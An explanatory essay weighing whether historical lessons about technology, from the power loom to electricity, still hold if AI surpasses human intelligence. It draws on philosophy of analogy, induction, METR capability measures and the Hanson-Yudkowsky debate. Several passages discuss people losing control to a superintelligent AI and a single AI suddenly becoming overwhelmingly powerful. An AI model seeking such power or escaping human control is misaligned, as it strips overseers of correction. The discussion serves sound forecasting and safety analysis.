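# Historical analogies for technological change, and whether they hold once AI exceeds human intelligence

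## What are the two historical patterns, and what would it mean for AI to pass human intelligence?

People use historical analogies for technological change to predict a new invention's effects from those of earlier ones. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use these analogies mostly to reassure. They point out that steam power, electricity and computers all caused alarm, but people ended up richer, still working and still in charge of the machines. Whether the comparison holds for a machine that can reason is disputed.

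In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November 2026 commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Rikki Schlott (2026) granted that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but still called history a helpful guide. A grimmer commentary in The Washington Times (2026), published in May, also relied on history. It argued that AI will bring disparities in wealth and opportunity, as earlier progress did, and that there is no reason to expect otherwise this time.

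The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, made a longer argument in September 2025. Its paper *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* presents AI as the latest result of ninety years of development, including Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s, the first mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s, and the program AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It attributes the recent leap to vast amounts of internet data, more processing power and cheap cloud computing. ITIF doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity alone, and thinks that for most consumers the move from offline life to the mobile internet was a bigger jump than the move from Google search to AI prompts. It adds that people still have to oversee AI in medicine, law, defence and research, and that AI cannot by itself grow food, build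 roads or fix plumbing.

The long history of the ideas behind AI concerns how it was developed, and an invention that develops slowly can still have sudden effects. The points about oversight and plumbing concern what AI cannot do at present, so they hold only as long as those limits remain.

The usual reply is that no earlier tool could think. A loom or a turbine did a fixed job that a person had chosen, but a machine that reasons better than people could also choose the job. The historian Adam Tooze objects to consoling analogies in general. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor side more with ITIF and expect AI to spread slowly. ITIF concedes that if AI really is "a technology like none before", it is much less reassuring that two centuries of invention brought no widespread job losses, social instability or loss of human worth.

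### The two arguments

Two different patterns tend to run together in this debate. One concerns the human condition, meaning the basic features of human life: birth, death, lifespan, the limits of body and mind, dependence on others, and humanity's place as the most capable reasoner. The argument from the unchanged-condition pattern goes like this:

1. Past technologies altered how people live but did not alter the human condition.
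2. The reasons why they did not will also hold for AI.
3. So AI will alter how people live and leave the human condition as it is.

The other pattern concerns the relation between people and their machines. The argument from the coexistence pattern has the same shape:

1. After some disruption, people settled into a stable arrangement with each new technology, in which they kept their work and their control.
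2. The causes of those settlements will also operate with AI.
3. So people will settle into a stable arrangement with AI and keep their work and their control.

Even if both premises of each argument are true, its conclusion is only likely. The first premise is a historical claim, which is a matter for historians. The second is a causal claim, and a reader can accept every fact about the power loom and still reject it. It requires that the background conditions persist, meaning the facts that held in every past case and on which the pattern depended. One obvious candidate is that people were always better at general reasoning than the things they invented.

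A second ITIF essay, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), argues that competition explains why the typical worker's pay grew at least fifteenfold without any explosion in profit rates. A firm that bought labour-saving machinery had to lower its prices because its rivals were installing the same machinery, so owners could not keep the gains for long. Anyone who applies this wage history to AI has to assume that the competition will continue, along with anything else that kept workers worth hiring.

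Either of the two patterns can fail without the other. If medicine stopped ageing and people lived for centuries while still running their firms and governments with ordinary tools, the human condition would change a great deal, but coexistence would hold. If an AI reasoned better than any human but only gave advice that people were free to ignore, people would still keep their work and their control.

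Most people could also lose their work without AI passing human intelligence, if robots with no general intelligence became good enough to do most paid jobs. People would still be born, age and die as before, and they would remain the best reasoners. The coexistence pattern can also hold only in part, since a population living off the profits of machines it owns would have lost its work but kept control.

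The two patterns overlap in one respect. If people are no longer the most capable reasoners, any control they keep must depend on something other than being more intelligent than what they control.

ITIF's argument relies mainly on the coexistence pattern, citing jobs, stability, and problems that people managed through evolving rules. Schlott's headline claim that technology makes lives better fits neither pattern, because lives can improve while the human condition stays the same, and they might also improve for people who have lost control and are merely well looked after.

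### What "passing human intelligence" could mean

Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies, which are technologies that spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. ITIF counts about half a dozen major ones in modern times, including fossil fuel energy, telecommunications and digital computing. The term describes how widely people use a technology, but not how much it can do without them, so it applies to electricity even though electricity cannot reason.

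Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, which explains some of the disagreement about whether AGI is close. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) defines it as machines that can do most of what a skilled human can do. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a narrower definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. ITIF doubts that there is a sharp boundary to cross, and expects the distinction between AGI and narrower AI to fade as systems improve. ITIF may well be right about the label, but AGI and narrower AI can still differ without a sharp boundary between them.

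Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. This is a much more demanding standard than AGI, which might only match a competent professional in each domain.

For the purpose of testing historical lessons, it helps to ask how much of human activity machines do better, and there are three levels.

At the lowest level, machines surpass people at single skills. This has happened many times, including in arithmetic, chess and Go. It can be hard on the people who had the skill, so each case tests whether the coexistence pattern holds in that field. But those people still have other things to do, and general reasoning is still left to humans.

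The next level is superiority at all cognitive tasks. By definition, humans would no longer be the most capable reasoners, so at least one part of the human condition would have changed. Whether lifespan or bodily limits also changed would depend on what people and machines did with the extra intelligence. The coexistence pattern would be less likely to hold, for two reasons. Displaced workers could still turn to physical work, but they could no longer count on mental work that machines do badly. People also could no longer count on out-thinking a machine that went wrong.

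At the highest level, machines are better than people at every task, including physical ones. ITIF's examples of roads and plumbing would then no longer be reassuring, and any lesson of the form "people moved on to what machines could not do" would no longer apply, because no such tasks would remain. People might still earn a living, since a machine may do a job better but cost too much, or a buyer may want a person. But the lesson relied on a different reason, which was that machines could not do some of the work.

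### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has gone further than the best mathematicians on some questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month, as it described in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". The result also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a space a needle can turn around in. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

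The most widely cited measure of general progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

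*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. It stood at about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

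Equal multiples on this scale are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

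The larger doubt is whether METR's long-run trend applies beyond the tasks it measures, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people and can't be scored automatically. METR also bases its task lengths on the times of people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project.

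Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier models were clearly below it.

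Tests on ordinary office work point the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, though the two in the title led Epoch's general index of AI capability. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark scores and real work partly to benchmark designers, who tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier AIs could do, and partly to developers, who sometimes train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

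So as of December 2026, AI is better than people at a long and growing list of individual skills, some of them very demanding, but not at every cognitive task. None of these tests includes physical work, so they cannot show that AI is better at every task.

People disagree about how far off the middle level is. Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

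Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds the companies' internal data far less impressive. He calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, projections based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's models handle in real use at the company, and 41 times longer than Google's figure. In one comparison, the projection is 26.7 hours and the OpenAI estimate is about twelve minutes, 133 times shorter. The two accounts of OpenAI can both be true, since a system may complete some tasks that take days and still fail too often on short, messy ones to reach 80 percent. Naam's ratios depend on converting scores from Epoch's index into METR's hours. He acknowledges critics who think the index is the wrong measure, or who suspect that some of the tasks employees set were impossible.

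Much of this depends on how training works. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and developers reward its successes, has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to see, as in choosing a new research direction. Nobody yet knows how far skill at the first kind of work carries over to the second. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

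## When does a pattern in history justify a prediction?

The second premise of each argument is that whatever produced the pattern in the past will also operate with AI. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have studied when such an assumption is justified, mostly without AI in mind.

### Arguing from one case to another

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies her scheme to Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets, with Earth in one column and Mars in the other. Both planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. Hesse called the similarities between the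 columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations are connections between facts in the same column, such as any link on Earth between having a moon and supporting life.

Reid's similarities are real, but his argument is weak because he had no evidence that moons or rotation have much to do with life. Hesse therefore required the vertical relations in the source to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the target turned out to lack something causally central to the source. For example, physicists once understood heat conduction by comparing it with the flow of a fluid. The total amount of fluid stays constant as it flows, and Hesse thought the comparison had to be abandoned once physicists found that this was not true of heat.

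A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The cold makes Mars today more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars was the better candidate for it.

The philosopher Paul Bartha turned this into two requirements in 2010. The first, "prior association", is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature someone wants to predict. The second, "potential for generalization", is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

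In an analogy between the power loom and AI, the loom is the source and AI is the target. Their similarities are horizontal relations. Both save labour, both alarmed the people whose work they did, and firms adopted both for profit. But the argument that people will still have work after AI depends on the vertical relation, which is the reason people still had work after the loom arrived. If the reason was that looms left many tasks only people could do, then an AI that leaves no such tasks is critically different, whatever else they share. If the reason was that cheap cloth left customers with more money for other things, the analogy might still hold, but it would matter whether people or AI made those things.

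Hesse's causal requirement is probably too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He knew of no causal link between these and the fluid's attraction to metal points, but he guessed that points would attract lightning too, and he was right. However, he ended his list with a call for an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that show an idea is worth investigating from analogies that make it probable. The idea that AI may turn out like electricity is easily worth investigating, but anyone who uses it as a reason not to worry needs the analogy to show that it is probable.

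John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that there is any general rule for good analogies. On his view, an analogy is justified by particular facts about the cases being compared. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred mountains, because sunlight catches peaks first on Earth. The inference was good because light behaves the same way in both places. Norton's view gives little help when nobody is sure what the two cases have in common, as is the case with AI.

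### Arguing from many cases

Most people who cite history in arguments about AI combine the loom with other cases, such as steam engines, telephones and computers, and infer that the next invention will turn out the same way. This induction seems to require much less knowledge of how any single case worked than an argument from the loom alone.

Bertrand Russell stated the principle in *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, that the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time. With enough cases the probability approaches certainty but never reaches it. In Russell's example of a failure, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken had more evidence that it would be fed that morning than on any earlier one.

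To predict whether the feeding would continue, the chicken needed to know why the man was feeding it. Russell makes a similar point about the sunrise. People expect the sun to rise because it always has, but they can also appeal to the laws of motion, under which a spinning body keeps spinning unless something interferes. Those laws rest on far more evidence than past sunrises alone. They also imply an exception, since a collision with a large enough body could stop the Earth's rotation. Similarly, balloons are an exception to the rule that unsupported bodies fall, but the same laws explain why stones fall and balloons rise.

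Russell also argued that experience cannot prove the principle of induction, since every argument from experience assumes it. That doubt applies as much to expecting the sun to rise or bread to nourish us as it does to any forecast about AI, so it gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another.

He also noted that a probability depends on the data someone has. Knowledge about causes can weaken an inference from the record even when the record contains no exceptions. A man who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but he should be less confident if he learns that colour varies a great deal within many animal species.

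### Putting a number on the record

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating how likely an unbroken pattern is to break. It assumes that each case has the same unknown chance of breaking the pattern, and that an observer considers every value of that chance equally likely before seeing any cases. After *n* cases without a break, the probability that the next case breaks the pattern is then 1/(*n* + 2).

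Suppose 20 major technologies have all ended in stable coexistence. The chance that the next one does not is then 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. This assumes that the next technology is the same kind of thing as the other 20. Suppose there is only a 70 percent chance that AI belongs with them, and that if it does not, the chance of a break is 50 percent. The total is then

(0.7 × 1/22) + (0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

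or about 18 percent, four times the original figure. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. What the sum does show is how little the length of the record matters once membership is in doubt. With 200 past cases instead of 20, the total falls only to about 15 percent. Changing the 70 percent has a much larger effect. At 90 percent the total is about 9 percent, and at 30 percent it is about 36 percent.

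The answer depends mostly on which past cases we judge AI to belong with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where a reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. Any event belongs to many classes, and they often give different answers. If the class is the half-dozen general-purpose technologies that ITIF counts, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance that AI will break the pattern, even if all six ended well. If it is machines that reason better than people, there are no past cases, and the rule gives 1 in 2. The chicken would likewise have felt safe judging by the mornings when the man came, but not judging by what happens to chickens on farms.

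The cases also have to be a fair sample, which is doubtful for past dangers, since only survivors are around to compile the list.

### Carrying a result to new conditions

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. In earlier data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some policymakers thought they could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment faded. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that statistical patterns in an economy depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when the rules change. A pattern from before the change may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after it, however well it fits the old data. Lucas wanted economists to model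 the decisions instead of extrapolating the pattern.

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, made the conditions for carrying a result elsewhere mathematically exact. They asked when researchers may take a causal effect learned from experiments on one population and apply it to another population where they can only observe. One of their formulas covers the common case in which the two populations differ in some background characteristic:

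`P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

Suppose doctors test a treatment in one city and want to know how well it will work in another.

- `x` is the treatment. `do(x)` means that someone gives people the treatment, as in an experiment, and does not just look at who happens to have taken it.
- `y` is the outcome, here recovery.
- `z` is a value of the background characteristic, here an age group. `Σ_z` means adding up the results for every age group.
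- `P` stands for probabilities in the city where the experiment took place, and `P*` for probabilities in the new city. The upright bar means "given".

`P(y | do(x), z)` is the chance that a treated person in age group `z` recovers in the first city, and `P*(z)` is that age group's share of the new city's population. If 60 percent of treated people under 50 recover and 20 percent of treated older people do, then 48 percent of treated people recover in a city where 70 percent are under 50. For a city where 40 percent are under 50, the formula gives (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36, or 36 percent.

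This works only if age accounts for every difference between the cities that affects recovery. The experiment must also have included every age group in the new city. If many people there are over 90 and nobody over 90 took part, the sum is missing the term for that group, and a larger experiment on younger people will not supply it.

Pearl and Bareinboim did not apply their formula to AI, as this paragraph does. Let `x` be the introduction of a powerful new technology, and let `y` be the outcome that people keep their work and their control. Let `z` indicate whether machines are less or more capable than people at general reasoning. Machines were less capable in all of the many historical cases, so the formula's term for more capable machines is missing. History is also worse evidence than an experiment, because countries did not adopt technologies such as steam engines at random.

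Without the missing term, the formula can give only a range. The earlier example used a 30 percent chance that AI falls outside the class and a made-up 50 percent chance of a break if it did. If that second number could be anything from zero to 100 percent, the total could be anything from about 3 to 33 percent.

All this suggests a way to test a historical lesson about AI:

1. Find the mechanism that produced the pattern.
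2. Find the background condition that the mechanism depended on.
3. Ask whether that condition would still hold if AI surpassed human general intelligence.

The man fed the chicken because he wanted it to grow. This mechanism depended on a background condition, that the chicken was worth more to him alive than dead. That was always going to stop being true, and someone who knew about farming could have predicted roughly when.

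If the condition fails, the pattern no longer supports the prediction, but the prediction may still come true for another reason. For example, a second mechanism may have been strong enough to produce the pattern on its own. Historians also disagree about mechanisms, so the first step of the method is often the hardest. But the method at least requires optimists and pessimists alike to say what they think will carry over, and anyone who thinks AI will break a pattern has to name the condition that will fail.

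### Outside views and inside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to forecast. Forecasters who take the inside view study the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the obstacles. With the outside view, they ignore most of those details and look at how similar cases turned out. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 discussion on the extropy-chat mailing list, cites Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's claim that when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

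There is good evidence from everyday planning that people predict better from their past record than from their plans. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When someone asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before the deadline.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long argued about whether the advice extends to AI. Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He thought people tended to pick analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

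*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the fullest version of the dispute, which took place on a blog in 2008. The two disagreed mainly about whether one AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. This disagreement came from one about method. Hanson placed AI in a series with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, including those that came with farming and industry, and relied on ideas that economists had tested on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence were largely his own, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky had to show that they worked.

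Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. If every part of a system behaves predictably, as with a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome that nobody has ever seen. If a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems", like student essays, the outside view works best. But if the underlying causes change, he thought the outside view fails too, because people end up arguing about which cases count as similar. The best they can do then is to take what he called the "weak inside view", picturing the causes and drawing rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

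Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, the trend would no longer be a reason to expect the same pace. He thought it safe to say that progress would speed up, but he gave no figure. His argument is close to the Lucas critique, with faster engineers in place of a new economic policy.

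Hanson replied that everyone has to simplify, and that the right simplification depends on the purpose. Someone judging how hard a hammer is to carry would look at its mass and volume, while someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall would look at its colour and texture. Yudkowsky answered that mass and volume are not quite enough, because a thin ten-foot pin has very little volume but is awkward to carry. People notice this because they picture putting the pin in a toolkit. He argued that causal reasoning has therefore already gone into choosing what to compare, and that anyone who groups farming, industry and AI together has already made most of the argument.

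When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

In "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter" (2010), Yudkowsky called the argument over which past cases are similar "reference class tennis". Hanson compared advanced AI with the invention of agriculture. Another contributor compared belief in a coming technological transformation with religious prophecies of a new world, none of which, he said, had come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life. Each comparison supports the forecast of the person who chose it, and only the outcome will show which was apt. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion, and that his case rested on much more than one projection. He proposed comparing how well each person's concepts had worked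 elsewhere. That seems a fair test, though it favours older concepts over ones made for a new situation.

Neither man's forecasts have been accurate enough to settle whose method is better. Notes by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, record Hanson's view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that, from an outside view, the AI boom looked like earlier ones. That comparison is hard to defend now that the boom's models have proved major mathematical conjectures. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he argued for in 2008 implied. Nor has a single AI suddenly overtaken everyone else so far. Instead, several companies have improved their models in competition with one another, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

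In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that support reference classes are not evidence for the other practices, but the shared name makes them seem equally well supported. Kokotajlo did not object to the practices themselves, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

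Others replied that most speakers make their meaning clear enough, and that intellectuals in general still pay too little attention to past cases. Yudkowsky doubted that a new name would help and suggested a test instead. Under his test, comparing a new case with the members of a class is only an analogy if the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. Looms, telephones and power stations differ greatly from one another, but AI differs from all of them in being able to reason. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on how much reasoning mattered to the pattern.

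### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this are mostly about history and philosophy, even when they look technical. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it, with strong and weak forms of each. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it only likely. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, also fit curves to long stretches of history but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, do not think anyone can usefully forecast that far ahead. Fisher and Severini note that the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

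They identify three questions that divide the camps:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it;
- how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology;
- whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated growth by extrapolating from past trends. In the 1900s Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now around 92 percent. Both men extended a curve without knowing enough about what was producing it.

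Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. Anyone who believes that AGI is coming must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The strongest version of this belief also requires certainty about all three claims. Fisher and Severini worry that confident predictions are self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

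This is a good objection to people who call AGI inevitable. It is less effective against people who think AGI is just likely enough to plan for. Exponential growth also does not seem necessary, since steady progress could reach AGI later. Asking what would happen if AI surpassed human intelligence does not require a view on whether it will. Skeptics who say that people will always adapt are also making a long-range prediction, and they need to support it with an argument too.

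### The objection that "AI is different" can excuse anything

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous 2026 essay, sharply criticises people who reject historical comparisons. It lists three arguments from experience and the standard reply to each. The first argument is that people can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia; the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human. The second is that AI need not single-mindedly maximise anything, since humans and chimpanzees do not; the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do it. The third is that scarce computing power keeps current AI from improving itself in a runaway loop; the reply is that a smarter system would find a way around the shortage.

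In each case, the author says, someone answers evidence about real things by describing a future system powerful enough to make that evidence irrelevant. No observation can count against such a system. If history is reassuring, they can reply that superintelligence lies outside the sample, and if there is a practical obstacle, that enough intelligence will overcome it. Because nobody has specified the system in detail, they can suppose it differs from past cases in whatever way they need. The author thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

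The essay also argues that forecasts deduced from general ideas have a poor record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Russia's revolutionaries, who debated "the working class" against "the people" and overlooked what now seems more important to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. Even with full archives, historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output. If people cannot agree on the causes of past events, the essay argues, they should do even worse at predicting something unprecedented by reasoning alone.

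I think this is right about many arguments for AI risk. The claim that AI is different could be used to justify any prediction if it comes with no account of how AI differs or why the difference matters. But the essay gives only one vivid example of a failed style of forecasting and doesn't count successes and failures, so the poor record is plausible rather than demonstrated.

A commenter that described itself as an AI agent named Luci replied that the doubt applies in both directions. If people cannot safely predict that AI will break from the past, they cannot safely predict that it will follow the past either, since placing it among earlier technologies is also a choice made with little evidence. Luci concluded that wide uncertainty is reasonable, and that it favours caution when the stakes are lopsided. The claim about uncertainty follows from the essay's own reasoning, but the claim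 about caution needs a further judgement about the downsides of caution, including the benefits that might be lost through delay.

Another reader accepted that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. But the reader argued that the failure of electricity and television to automate all mental work is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. On questions such as whether people might lose control of AI, the reader saw no good alternative to conceptual thinking and recommended humility about it.

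The reply about mechanisms seems the stronger of the two because it can be checked against evidence, as the essay requires. If someone claims that AI differs from earlier technologies in a specific way, people can check which tasks AI does, whether firms still need workers beside it, and whether it speeds up AI research. The essay's remark that current systems show no self-improvement is already harder to defend in its strongest form, now that OpenAI uses its automated research intern. But if AI became very capable and firms kept hiring people for the same reasons as before, anyone who had predicted a break from the historical pattern would have to explain why the difference they named had not mattered.

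## Have past technologies left the human condition unchanged?

One argument from history starts from the claim that earlier technologies changed how people live but left the human condition unchanged. Whether this is true depends heavily on which features of life count as basic.

### Competing lists

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt listed the conditions of human existence as life itself, birth and death, worldliness, plurality and the Earth. Worldliness means that people live among things they have made, many of which outlast them. Plurality means that they live among other people, no two of whom are alike. Arendt matched three kinds of activity to these conditions. Labour meets the needs of the living body, work produces lasting objects, and action, above all politics, takes place directly between people.

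By this list, technology had changed very little by 1958. The first artificial satellite had gone into orbit the year before, and Arendt thought that moving to another planet would be the most radical change in the human condition anyone could imagine. She also suspected that people who hoped to live far beyond a hundred wanted to escape the human condition. But she also used the term in a broader sense, in which anything people make and go on living with becomes a condition of their lives. In that sense every lasting invention has changed the human condition, so the claim that past technologies left it unchanged is false by definition.

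In *The Future of Humanity* (2007), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which "fundamental features" of the human condition might change in the long run. His examples include human extinction, a transformation of human biology, machine intelligence surpassing biological intelligence, and radical changes in population or quality of life. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the list. He also credits technology with much of the long-run change in "basic parameters of the human condition", such as world population, life expectancy and the nature of work. By that standard too, past technologies have changed the human condition.

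The list used here so far, which runs from birth and death to humanity's place as the most capable reasoner, falls somewhere between Arendt's and Bostrom's. An AI that reasoned better than any human would immediately change Bostrom's list but leave Arendt's intact, at least at first, because her conditions don't include being the best reasoner.

Anyone can defend the claim that past technologies left the human condition unchanged if they can drop whatever has changed from the list of what the human condition includes. To test the claim fairly, people have to settle that list before they look at the historical record.

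### What changed after 1800

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being and power that scholars have estimated back to 1000 BCE, and found six.

| Measure | Before industrialisation | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, worldwide | 25 to 30 years | about 66 years |
| Output per person, worldwide, in 1990 dollars | roughly 90 to 200 | 6,539 |
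| Share of people in extreme poverty | nearly everyone | far lower |
| Energy captured per person, in the leading regions | rose very slowly | many times higher |
| War-making capacity, in the leading regions | tiny by modern standards | vastly higher |
| Share of people living in democracies | under 1 percent | far higher |

Although war-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, Muehlhauser uses it as a proxy for technological power in general, since a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods.

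All six measures turn sharply towards longer, richer and freer lives shortly after 1800. No other event in recorded history had a comparable effect on them, including the Black Death, which Muehlhauser estimates killed nearly 10 percent of the world's people. In a shorter post, he summed up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." He assumes that industrialisation caused most of the change, though he admits this is hard to prove.

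People who lived through the early decades of industrialization would not have noticed much improvement in their lives. *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, by the economic historian Daniel Gallardo Albarrán (2022), describes a measure of English welfare that combines income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality. It fell by about 0.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, then rose by 0.7 percent a year until 1850. Annual working time rose from about 2,500 to 3,200 hours between 1760 and 1850. Gallardo Albarrán thinks workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850.

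Most of Muehlhauser's measures concern how people live, which both sides agree has changed. Life expectancy is an exception, because lifespan is on the list of basic features. Ten thousand years ago, about half of all children died before the age of five. In the 1500s, a quarter to a third still did in England, Sweden and Switzerland. Today, fewer than one baby in ten dies in almost every country. Most parents no longer expect to bury a child, as they could for most of history, and this almost certainly counts as a change in the human condition.

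However, the average lifespan rose because fewer people died early, and nobody has learned to stop ageing. An 80-year-old in 2026 is in much the same position as an 80-year-old in ancient Rome, except that medicine is better and far more people reach that age.

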